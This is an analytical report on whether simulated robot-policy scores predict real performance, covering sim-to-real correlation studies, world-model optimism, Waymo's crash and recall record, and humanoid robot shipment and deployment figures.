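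Results from short trials also leave out the work people do to keep the robot running. OpenAI's researchers wiped the block with a sticky cloth between some trials to keep the camera's view clean. They ran some tests at different times because the hand kept breaking, and each repair could change how it behaved. A customer would have to pay someone to do this cleaning and maintenance.

A success rate usually doesn't show how long each success took. OpenAI's hand had up to 80 seconds for each turn of the block, which may be acceptable in research but would rarely be fast enough on a packing line.

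Laboratory tests also tend to give the robot only instructions it can carry out. In a simulated *InstructMove* test, Zhao and colleagues asked a policy based on π0.5 for an absent object, and it lifted something else in 66 of 100 scenes. A warehouse robot that did this would send the customer the wrong item, but an ordinary pick-and-place test would not reveal the problem.

A new site can also require more work. The *Zero-HLM* policies learned in a copy of one room. If their accuracy depends on that copy, a second customer's room would need its own reconstruction, new demonstrations and another round of training. More general policies avoid some of this work, but *MolmoB0T* warns that reliable deployment may still require data from the robot's workplace, including its failures there and people's interventions. A maker can collect that data only once a robot is on site, which in practice means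 during a pilot.

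## Studies of whether simulated scores predict real ones

A team improving a robot may have dozens of versions of a policy to compare. A hundred physical trials of each would occupy a robot and an operator for a long time, so the team will probably score most versions in simulation. If it trusts those scores, it may also use them to set dates, for example by planning a pilot for the month when it expects simulated success to reach 95%.

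Several research groups have tested whether simulated scores predict real ones by running the same policies in simulation and on physical robots. In the better simulators, the policy with the highest score is usually also the best on the robot, but the simulated success rates are much less accurate. One simulator overstated some policies' success by 31 percentage points. In another, the success rate was 0% on a task that the physical robot completed 70% of the time.

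### How researchers measure agreement

Imagine a chart with one point for each policy, showing its real success rate R on one axis and its simulated success rate S on the other. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² )

S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all policies. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and close to 0 if the two scores have no linear relationship.

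Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks (first, second, third) instead of their scores. It is 1 when simulation ranks the policies in the same order as real-world tests and −1 when it exactly reverses that order.

Spearman correlation does not reflect how much the policies' real success rates differ, although misordering two nearly equal policies does little harm. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) accounts for the size of these differences. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average violation over all the policies, so zero means that simulation ordered every pair correctly.

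| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real difference in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 0.10 (with B) |
| B | 70% | 85% | 0.10 (with A) |
| C | 40% | 50% | 0 |

In this invented example, MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.87 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. A team that chose the policy with the best simulated score would pick B, whose real success rate is 10 percentage points below that of the best policy.

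None of these measures shows whether the simulated scores are too high or too low overall. If simulation had given the three policies 98%, 97% and 94%, both correlations would be 1 and MMRV would be zero, yet policy C would fail 30 times in 500 simulated jobs and 300 times in 500 real ones.

### Rankings that held on physical robots

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a programme that tests robots at many sites. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. This agreement concerns average performance over many scenes, because the simulated homes were not copies of the rooms in the real trials. The scoring also differed slightly, since RoboArena gave partial credit while a simulated pick counted only if the robot lifted the object at least a centimetre. For opening and closing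 things, the correlation was positive but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

The wording of the instruction affected the comparison. Physical Intelligence's older model, π0, came within one point of its successor, π0.5, when the instruction used verbs common in the policies' training data, but was 14 points behind with other wording.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) matched the simulation more closely to the real setup. Hickok built a digital twin of an SO-101, a 3D-printed arm with about $120 to $150 of parts, and its table. Four policies learned the tasks from simulated demonstrations alone. The fifth entry, an agent based on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each entry attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real table.

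| Policy | Simulated successes in 45 | Real successes in 45 | Overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation ranked all five policies in their real-world order, which is unlikely to be luck because there are 120 possible orders. But some of the real differences were tiny. The last two policies were one success apart, and the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 on the real arm could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.66 to 0.97. MMRV was zero, but its interval extends to 0.169, so the data do not rule out that the simulator sometimes reverses large differences.

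Every simulated score was too high, but by different amounts, so subtracting a fixed number would not correct them. GR00T put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok largely blames the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easy to knock out of place. Many of the larger objects were also smaller in simulation than in reality. Both errors are simple to correct once someone notices them.

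The simulator in *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite bias, mostly underestimating real success. It reconstructs a robot's workspace from a short video. The researchers trained three policies on real demonstrations and tested them on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for one task and 0.99 for the other, and MMRV was zero for both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success, except for one policy on the fruit task, where the two were equal.

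These results are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because a simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. With 15 trials per policy and task, each trial changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so each underestimate amounts to only one or two trials.

The opposite biases may come partly from differences in training data. Hickok's policies learned in simulation and did better there, while Sato and colleagues' policies learned from the real robot and did better in reality. This explanation would fit the way training exploits a simulator's errors, but the two studies cannot confirm it because they also used different robots, tasks and simulators.

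### When the task needs precision

A simulator can also be accurate for some tasks and badly wrong for others. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares real and simulated results for one policy on eight tasks. The comparison shows whether simulated scores predict which tasks are difficult, but not which of two policies is better.

The company had tuned the simulated arms until they followed recorded movements to within millimetres. On five general tasks, such as putting a spoon in a bowl, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three precision tasks, such as stacking cups, reduced the correlation to 0.74. The report's headline figure of 0.84 also covers all eight tasks, but is based on a progress score that gives credit for partly completed attempts.

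The gap between simulated and real scores was largest when the robot had to place a pair of glasses on a shelf with both arms. It succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. The policy had learned only from real data, and in simulation its first try tended to fail. The legs of the glasses could then fold, a situation its training had not covered. Failed tries mattered less with spoons. The simulated robot typically needed about ten tries to pick one up, compared with one for the real robot, but it still succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 100% in reality.

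A team that relied on the simulated score for the glasses might have abandoned or postponed a skill that already worked fairly well. The simulated success rate for the spoon was only 20 points too low, but it could also mislead the team, because the robot behaved quite differently in simulation than in reality. A customer paying for speed would care if the robot needed ten attempts per spoon.

### The re-test of SIMPLER

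SIMPLER's developers introduced MMRV and showed in 2024 that their simulator could rank policies as tests on a real robot did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested SIMPLER again on a new setup, alongside two other simulators. The study compared five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, using 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones. It also varied the conditions by changing the lighting or image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle.

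| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Range across types of change | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0 to 1 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. According to its MMRV, the largest real difference it reversed for each policy averaged about 13 points. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but did not correlate with it when the lighting or image quality changed. Validating a simulator for one type of change is therefore weak evidence that it works for another, even with the same robot and policies.

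Part of the disagreement may be noise. The researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, or about 45 per policy for each type. With 45 trials each, two policies that succeed about half the time must differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the real ranking was uncertain too. But all three simulators were compared with the same real results, and SIMPLER did worst. It also has no test for unfamiliar objects, so its average covers only three types of change.

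The simulators also differed in which changes reduced performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. A team using VLA-Arena could spend months improving how its policy handles new layouts, then find that unfamiliar objects still cause most of the failures for customers.

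Briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations from REALM raised the simulator's average Spearman correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the policies had been struggling with the simulator's unfamiliar appearance. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator showed the policies' weaknesses less accurately than with none. The researchers needed real results to identify the best number, so a team without them would have to guess. They tested only one type of robot and caution against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

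### Learned world models that predict success

Some developers test policies in learned world models, which predict the camera images that would follow each of the robot's actions. The policy receives these images in place of real ones, and developers don't have to write equations for how a rope or a pile of small objects moves.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) found that policies' simulated scores correlated strongly with their real performance. They built models for six real tasks, including routing a rope and sweeping a pile. The models ran for more than ten minutes at a time on one consumer graphics card.

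Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, so a video model trained on them may predict success whatever the robot does. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for such models, the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a clean lift.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often a world model predicts success for attempts that fail. They altered the robot's actions in recordings of successful attempts from a conventional simulator, for example by weakening its grip or making it let go too early. They then replayed the altered actions to see which attempts now failed. A world model further trained on its official data predicted success for about 80% of 484 such failures. On average, it rated failed attempts almost as highly as successful ones.

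Training on altered attempts, both failed and successful, reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four separate runs. In the run with the lowest figure, however, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly judged to be failures rose from 31% to 38%. The team also tested a physical arm that picked up and placed a cup. The predicted images looked more like success in 27 of 30 real failures before the new training and in 10 of 30 after it.

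Such optimism affects weak policies most, because they have more failures for the model to miss. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares a model designed to reduce this problem with an earlier one. It fits a straight line to the earlier model's scores, which implies that a policy that always failed would still get a success rate of about 9%. The new model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The paper measured this error against a conventional simulator, so the error against a physical robot could be larger.

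A simulator can overestimate how often policies succeed and still rank them well. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot, but one tracked the differences between three policies better than the other. The study ran only five real trials per policy and task, so this is weak evidence about either model.

A world model can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports such errors in tests of seven world models, including the one that tracked success rates best. In one case, the robot failed while placing an object, but the model predicted a failure while carrying it. An engineer relying on that prediction would try to fix the wrong part of the movement.

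### Setting dates by simulated scores

These studies support using simulation to choose between policies if a team has first compared simulated and real results for its own robot and type of task. That comparison can take little robot time. At the median times Hickok reports, the 225 real trials took roughly five hours, not counting resets and scoring. The team can then reject weak policies in simulation and save physical trials for the best few. This works best early in a project, when the differences between policies are large.

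The studies do not support using a simulated score to measure readiness. The best policy in Hickok's study succeeded in 64% of real trials, while the invented customers of the warehouse robot Porter needed at least 96%. Late in a project, a team may need to tell a policy that works 99% of the time from one that works 99.5% of the time. Simulators that are wrong by 7 to 31 points cannot reliably do that, however many simulated trials the team runs.

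Progress in simulation is also a poor predictor of progress on the real robot. In Hickok's results, π0.5 scored 24 points higher than MolmoAct2 in simulation but only two points higher in reality, while Galaxea 0.5 scored 11 points higher than GR00T in simulation and 29 points higher in reality. These are different policies rather than successive versions of one, and the real scores are uncertain. Still, a team that extrapolated from its simulated scores to estimate when its robot would reach 95% could get a date that was far too early or far too late.

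A success rate can also leave out how long a job takes. Hickok's simulator paused while the language model was computing, and the time the real arm spent waiting for the model didn't count toward its time limit. The agent had the highest score both in simulation and on the real arm, but its median real attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5. Galaxea 0.5 would be closer to deployment for a customer who needs a bin every minute, despite its lower score.

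Validation also does not carry over automatically to a new setup. SIMPLER's original results did not predict how it would do in the re-test, and even the way a team recreates a room can affect how well simulated results match real ones. In a study Hickok cites, the correlation between the two was 0.90 when the objects and scene were modelled carefully, compared with 0.51 for a default reconstruction. A maker like Porter's would therefore need new paired trials whenever the robot, the task or the type of warehouse changed substantially, and its schedule should include time for them.

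## Fleet records: robotaxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, has run its driving software through billions of simulated miles. By November 2026 it had about 4,500 cars and carried passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. No other robot programme that relies so heavily on simulation has served the public for as long. American regulators require robotaxi companies to report their crashes, so outsiders can check much of the results.

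### From one passenger to 15 cities

The project gave its first ride on public roads without a driver in 2015, when a blind man travelled alone through Austin. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. From October 2020, anyone there could hail a car with nobody behind the wheel. Deployment took six, nine or eleven years from the project's start, depending on which of these events counts as deployment.

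Waymo began carrying large numbers of passengers later still, going from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

| Date | Stage | Miles on public roads | Simulated miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | First paid rides | about 10 million, nearly all with a safety driver | 10 billion by mid-2019 |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix | over 20 million, nearly all with a safety driver | over 15 billion |
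| February 2023 | Small driverless service | first million without a driver | no figure |
| December 2025 | Five metropolitan areas | 171 million without a driver | no figure |
| February 2026 | Expansion under way | nearly 200 million without a driver | "billions" |
| June 2026 | More than ten cities | 271 million without a driver, in five areas | no figure |

The driverless mileages come from Waymo. Waymo (2023) announced the first million miles, along with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists some of the later totals. Around 2019, Waymo was simulating roughly 1,000 miles for each mile it drove. Waymo (2026) mentions only "billions" of simulated miles, so outsiders can't tell whether that ratio has since risen or fallen.

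Expansion has sped up sharply, with the first five areas taking almost 17 years and the next ten less than one. Waymo had promised only five new cities for 2026 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless rides for its own employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By 2 September it was opening the service to the public in three of those cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

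### What Waymo simulates

Waymo uses simulation largely for testing. The basic method is to replay a recorded drive with a new version of the software in control and see what it does differently. If the new version turns where the old one went straight, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have seen, so the simulator has to generate the missing views and simulate how other drivers would have reacted.

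In February 2026 the company announced the Waymo World Model, a learned world model for this purpose. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that generates interactive scenes, and it produces laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car does, where other road users are, or the weather. They can ask, for example, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the readings a Waymo car's sensors would have produced.

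The model is also meant to simulate events too rare to record on the road. The announcement shows a tornado, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. It doesn't report how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. This matters because the learned world models tested for robot arms often predicted success when the robot would have failed.

One scene in the announcement shows a flooded cul-de-sac. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued a flood-related recall a few months later. A company may be able to simulate a situation and still deploy cars that cannot handle it.

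New places and new vehicles still need real driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. In Dallas, it carried people from a waiting list for about six months before opening the service to everyone, and it planned separate driverless tests on the city's freeways. It put a specialist back on board when it began running its software on the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

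The fleet record cannot show how long Waymo would have taken without simulation, because nobody has run the same programme without simulators. Comparing companies doesn't help much, since they also differ in money, sensors and choice of city. Simulated miles can't be converted directly into years saved either. When Waymo's driverless total stood at 170 million miles, the company put its driving at over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 10 billion miles would take about 48 years. But engineers may replay one difficult junction thousands of times in simulation, and those miles are less useful than miles through thousands of different junctions. The record does show that, even with 15 billion simulated miles, Waymo needed eleven years to offer the public a driverless ride in one part of one metropolitan area.

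### Crashes compared with human drivers

Fleet records are much better at showing what happens once the cars are in real traffic. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

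| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table are calculated with the usual formula for counts of rare events, treating the human rate as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

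The improvement varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and those involving pedestrians by 93%. Front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell by only 48%. They include cases where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which Waymo's software can do less to prevent.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. Others can repeat the calculation because the crash reports come from a federal database and Waymo publishes the case numbers and mileage, but they have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

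Waymo's cars also did better than human drivers in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. They had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

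*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, across all the driverless operators that report to the government, so it does not depend on anyone's mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's about which types of crash fell most, but they do not show how often driverless cars crash.

In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and the ten newest areas. It also pools every version of the software, so a recent version could be worse than average without it showing in the totals. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a good result does not show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive person.

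Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which matters more than it used to. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September 2026 were driven without a rider. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for moderate crashes, but it doesn't show how much of the 95% reduction in serious crashes comes from empty seats.

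It is also unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. However, it has driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need for such a comparison.

### The power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but the company had also set the cars to request confirmation from a remote employee in some cases, a precaution from its early days. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service and had the cars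 pull over and park.

For comparison, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026. If only a quarter of the 7,000 dark signals had led to a request, San Francisco alone would have produced about as many requests in less than a day, from a smaller fleet than Waymo has now.

One car tested at one dark junction would probably have passed, since it would have requested help, received an answer and driven on. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once. Months of quiet operation had produced plenty of requests for help, but never so many together. To find the failure in simulation, engineers would have had to think of a citywide power cut and model the whole fleet and its support staff. The outage is also a real example of failures that are not independent.

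Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. It also said it would refine the confirmation rule to suit a larger fleet.

### Freeways and school buses

Later problems involved the driving itself. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The state's DMV barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

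Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California in 2026. The first lasted more than two months.

The company also filed two recalls. One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no lasting fix ready by the end of November, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had corrected with a software update before filing. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871.

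A software update can reach thousands of cars overnight without fixing the problem it was meant to fix. In late 2025 Waymo issued an update to stop its cars from driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Because the fleet was growing, the number of incidents might have risen even if the update partly worked, but it clearly had not eliminated the problem.

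Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes or, in its recall filing, with the school buses, so these incidents add nothing to the crash totals. A car that drives past construction workers in a closed lane endangers them even if it does not touch them, but a crash rate will not reflect that danger until someone gets hurt.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was ahead of Waymo for a time. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just knocked down, and the company was not fully open about the incident. Cruise suspended its service within weeks, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024. A forecast based on technical progress would not have allowed for one crash, and the company's handling of it, undoing years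 of development.

Zoox, owned by Amazon, uses a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people whose applications it had accepted. A free service like this would be a pilot under the California utilities regulator's definition. Brooks judged Zoox to be about two years behind Waymo.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 ordinary Teslas, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. By October, it had reported at least seven accidents. Paid rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began there on 3 September 2026, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. Eight months earlier Brooks had called such a vehicle years away from realistic deployment.

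In December 2026 Tesla said that it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas and that its robotaxis had driven over 10 million autonomous miles. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he knew of "zero injuries". *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that nobody has audited these figures. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the state register listed 1,107 Cybercabs in late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Some of the rest may have been waiting to enter service.

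Waymo's human benchmark is a rough check on the injury claim. Over 10 million miles in Austin, human drivers would have about two crashes with serious injuries and more than 30 with any reported injury. Tesla could easily have had no serious-injury crashes by luck. Having no injuries at all would be remarkable, if Tesla counts injuries as Waymo does and drove all the miles without an employee on board. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's unsupervised driving at one million miles, so that figure and the 10 million may not measure the same thing.

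### Whether a car with remote help drives itself

All of these services have relied on remote staff. The industry grades automation from 0 to 5, and a level 4 car should never need a person to take over within its permitted area and weather. Brooks argues that robotaxis look like level 4 but fall somewhat short of it, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do.

Brooks describes one such case on a steep street in San Francisco. A Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load hanging off the back, and Brooks stood in its way each time. Eventually the car began to turn round, stopped halfway, then finished the turn and left. Brooks infers that a remote employee had told it where to go.

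Waymo replies that its staff give the car information in unusual situations while the software keeps driving. It cites an outside audit that found that its remote help follows industry practice and that its cars are autonomous. The industry's standard distinguishes remote assistance, which means advising the car, from remote driving, and under that distinction Waymo's cars qualify for level 4. Tesla's cars are harder to classify because Musk said in December that employees move stuck Cybercabs remotely, which sounds closer to remote driving.

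How often robotaxis need help matters more to a timetable than the label does. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that they were believed to need help every few miles. Waymo's filings for the third quarter, which Hubbard analysed, list 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles. That is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The filings may leave out requests that staff answered while the car kept moving, but the rate Brooks described now looks far too high for Waymo.

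Brooks's economic argument is stronger. A robotaxi saves the cost of a driver but adds the cost of remote staff, cleaners and people to close doors that passengers leave open, so whether the business is profitable will depend on how often humans have to intervene. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. For a fleet of that size, the average is less than one remote stop per car per day. At that rate, one employee could look after many cars, though perhaps not when traffic lights fail.

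However, the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from the second quarter to the third, including miles driven without a paying passenger. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to five times its present size, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). If its cars keep needing help at the same rate, the larger fleet will need about five times as much help in total.

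## Fleet records: humanoid, warehouse and factory robots

Humanoid robots lack a long public record like Waymo's. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, but only a minority went to factories and warehouses. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility, has one of the better-documented records of paid work, with about 65,000 hours logged by September. Amazon has deployed more than a million warehouse robots, most of them much simpler than humanoids.

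### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts global humanoid shipments from January to June at over 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 from July to September, and that most of the growth came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues.

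Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global (SAG) and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that included only Chinese makers. The highest count is more than one and a half times the lowest, but all three organizations agree that shipments grew several-fold.

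Counterpoint also estimates what the robots are for. The last column applies its percentages to 22,000 robots.

| Use, January to June 2026 | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and producing training data | over 60% | over 13,200 |
| Service and guidance, including shops | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

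About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped therefore went to factories and warehouses. Probably fewer were doing routine work, because a shipped robot may be in a pilot or still waiting for its first task.

Some robots in the top row are deployed in the strict sense. Companies in China rent out humanoids for live performances, and a robot that dances at paid events every week is doing the job its customer pays for. Others are used to develop future robots. The Chinese maker Leju, for example, has supplied humanoids to centres that produce training data. AgiBot, the largest maker, also lists data collection among its robots' uses, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

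Many of the shipped robots are models that researchers also use in simulation experiments. Unitree shipped over 7,000 humanoids in the half-year, mainly from its G1 series, which sells well in research and education. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy for the G1 in 15 minutes, and Yang and colleagues used the robot for their carrying tasks. Fast training may well have helped sell the G1, but a laboratory that buys one is usually still working out what it can do.

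SAG puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. In Counterpoint's figures, service, manufacturing and warehouse robots together make up only 37%. The firms probably define commercial use differently, since the term could cover anything from a shop guide to a rented dancer. SAG's figure is therefore poor evidence that most humanoids do factory work.

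Few humanoids seem to go to homes. Less than 3% of shipments, or fewer than 700 robots, fall outside the uses Counterpoint lists, although it may have counted some household robots under entertainment or service.

Counts for 2025 have similar problems. Omdia, another research firm, counted 13,000 humanoids shipped that year, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000 installed. Robots have to be shipped before they can be installed, so the two firms must be counting different machines or using different information.

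Revenue suggests that most of these robots are fairly cheap. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts worldwide revenue in 2025 at just over $500 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 16,000 robots. By comparison, Agility plans to charge about $200,000 for its next Digit.

### Digit in warehouses and factories

Digit walks on two legs and has grippers instead of fingers. It mostly moves totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use to carry goods. New Market Pitch, which sells market research on humanoids, lists Digit's main sites as of mid-2026 in its *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*.

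| Customer and place | Task | Stage | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | Moving totes from wheeled robots to conveyors | Paid since June 2024 | Over 100,000 totes by November 2025 |
| Schaeffler, South Carolina | Carrying 25-pound baskets of bearing parts from a press to a washer | In use since early 2025 | Eight-hour daily shifts, one robot confirmed |
| Toyota, Ontario | Unloading totes of car parts | Paid agreement in February 2026 after a year-long pilot | Expanding to 7 to 10 robots |
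| Mercado Libre, Texas | Filling online orders | Agreement in December 2025 | No operating figures |
| Amazon, Washington State | Handling empty totes | Testing since October 2023 | No operating figures |

Agility was founded in 2015 and signed its first long-term commercial contract about nine years later, after a pilot at GXO, a logistics company, that began in late 2023 and lasted well under a year. Expansion has been slow since then. GXO plans to add Agility's Digit robot at two more American warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start, more than two and a half years after the first contract.

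Training speed probably doesn't explain much of that wait, because Digit could already move totes. New Market Pitch attributes the wait to safety certification, installing robots at each customer's site, and the need for more service staff.

At a trade show in 2025, one Digit robot moved 66 totes an hour and completed 98% to 100% of its cycles. At that speed, a single robot would need about 1,500 hours to move 100,000 totes, or 38 weeks at 40 hours a week. GXO's site took almost a year and a half to move that many, using an undisclosed number of robots.

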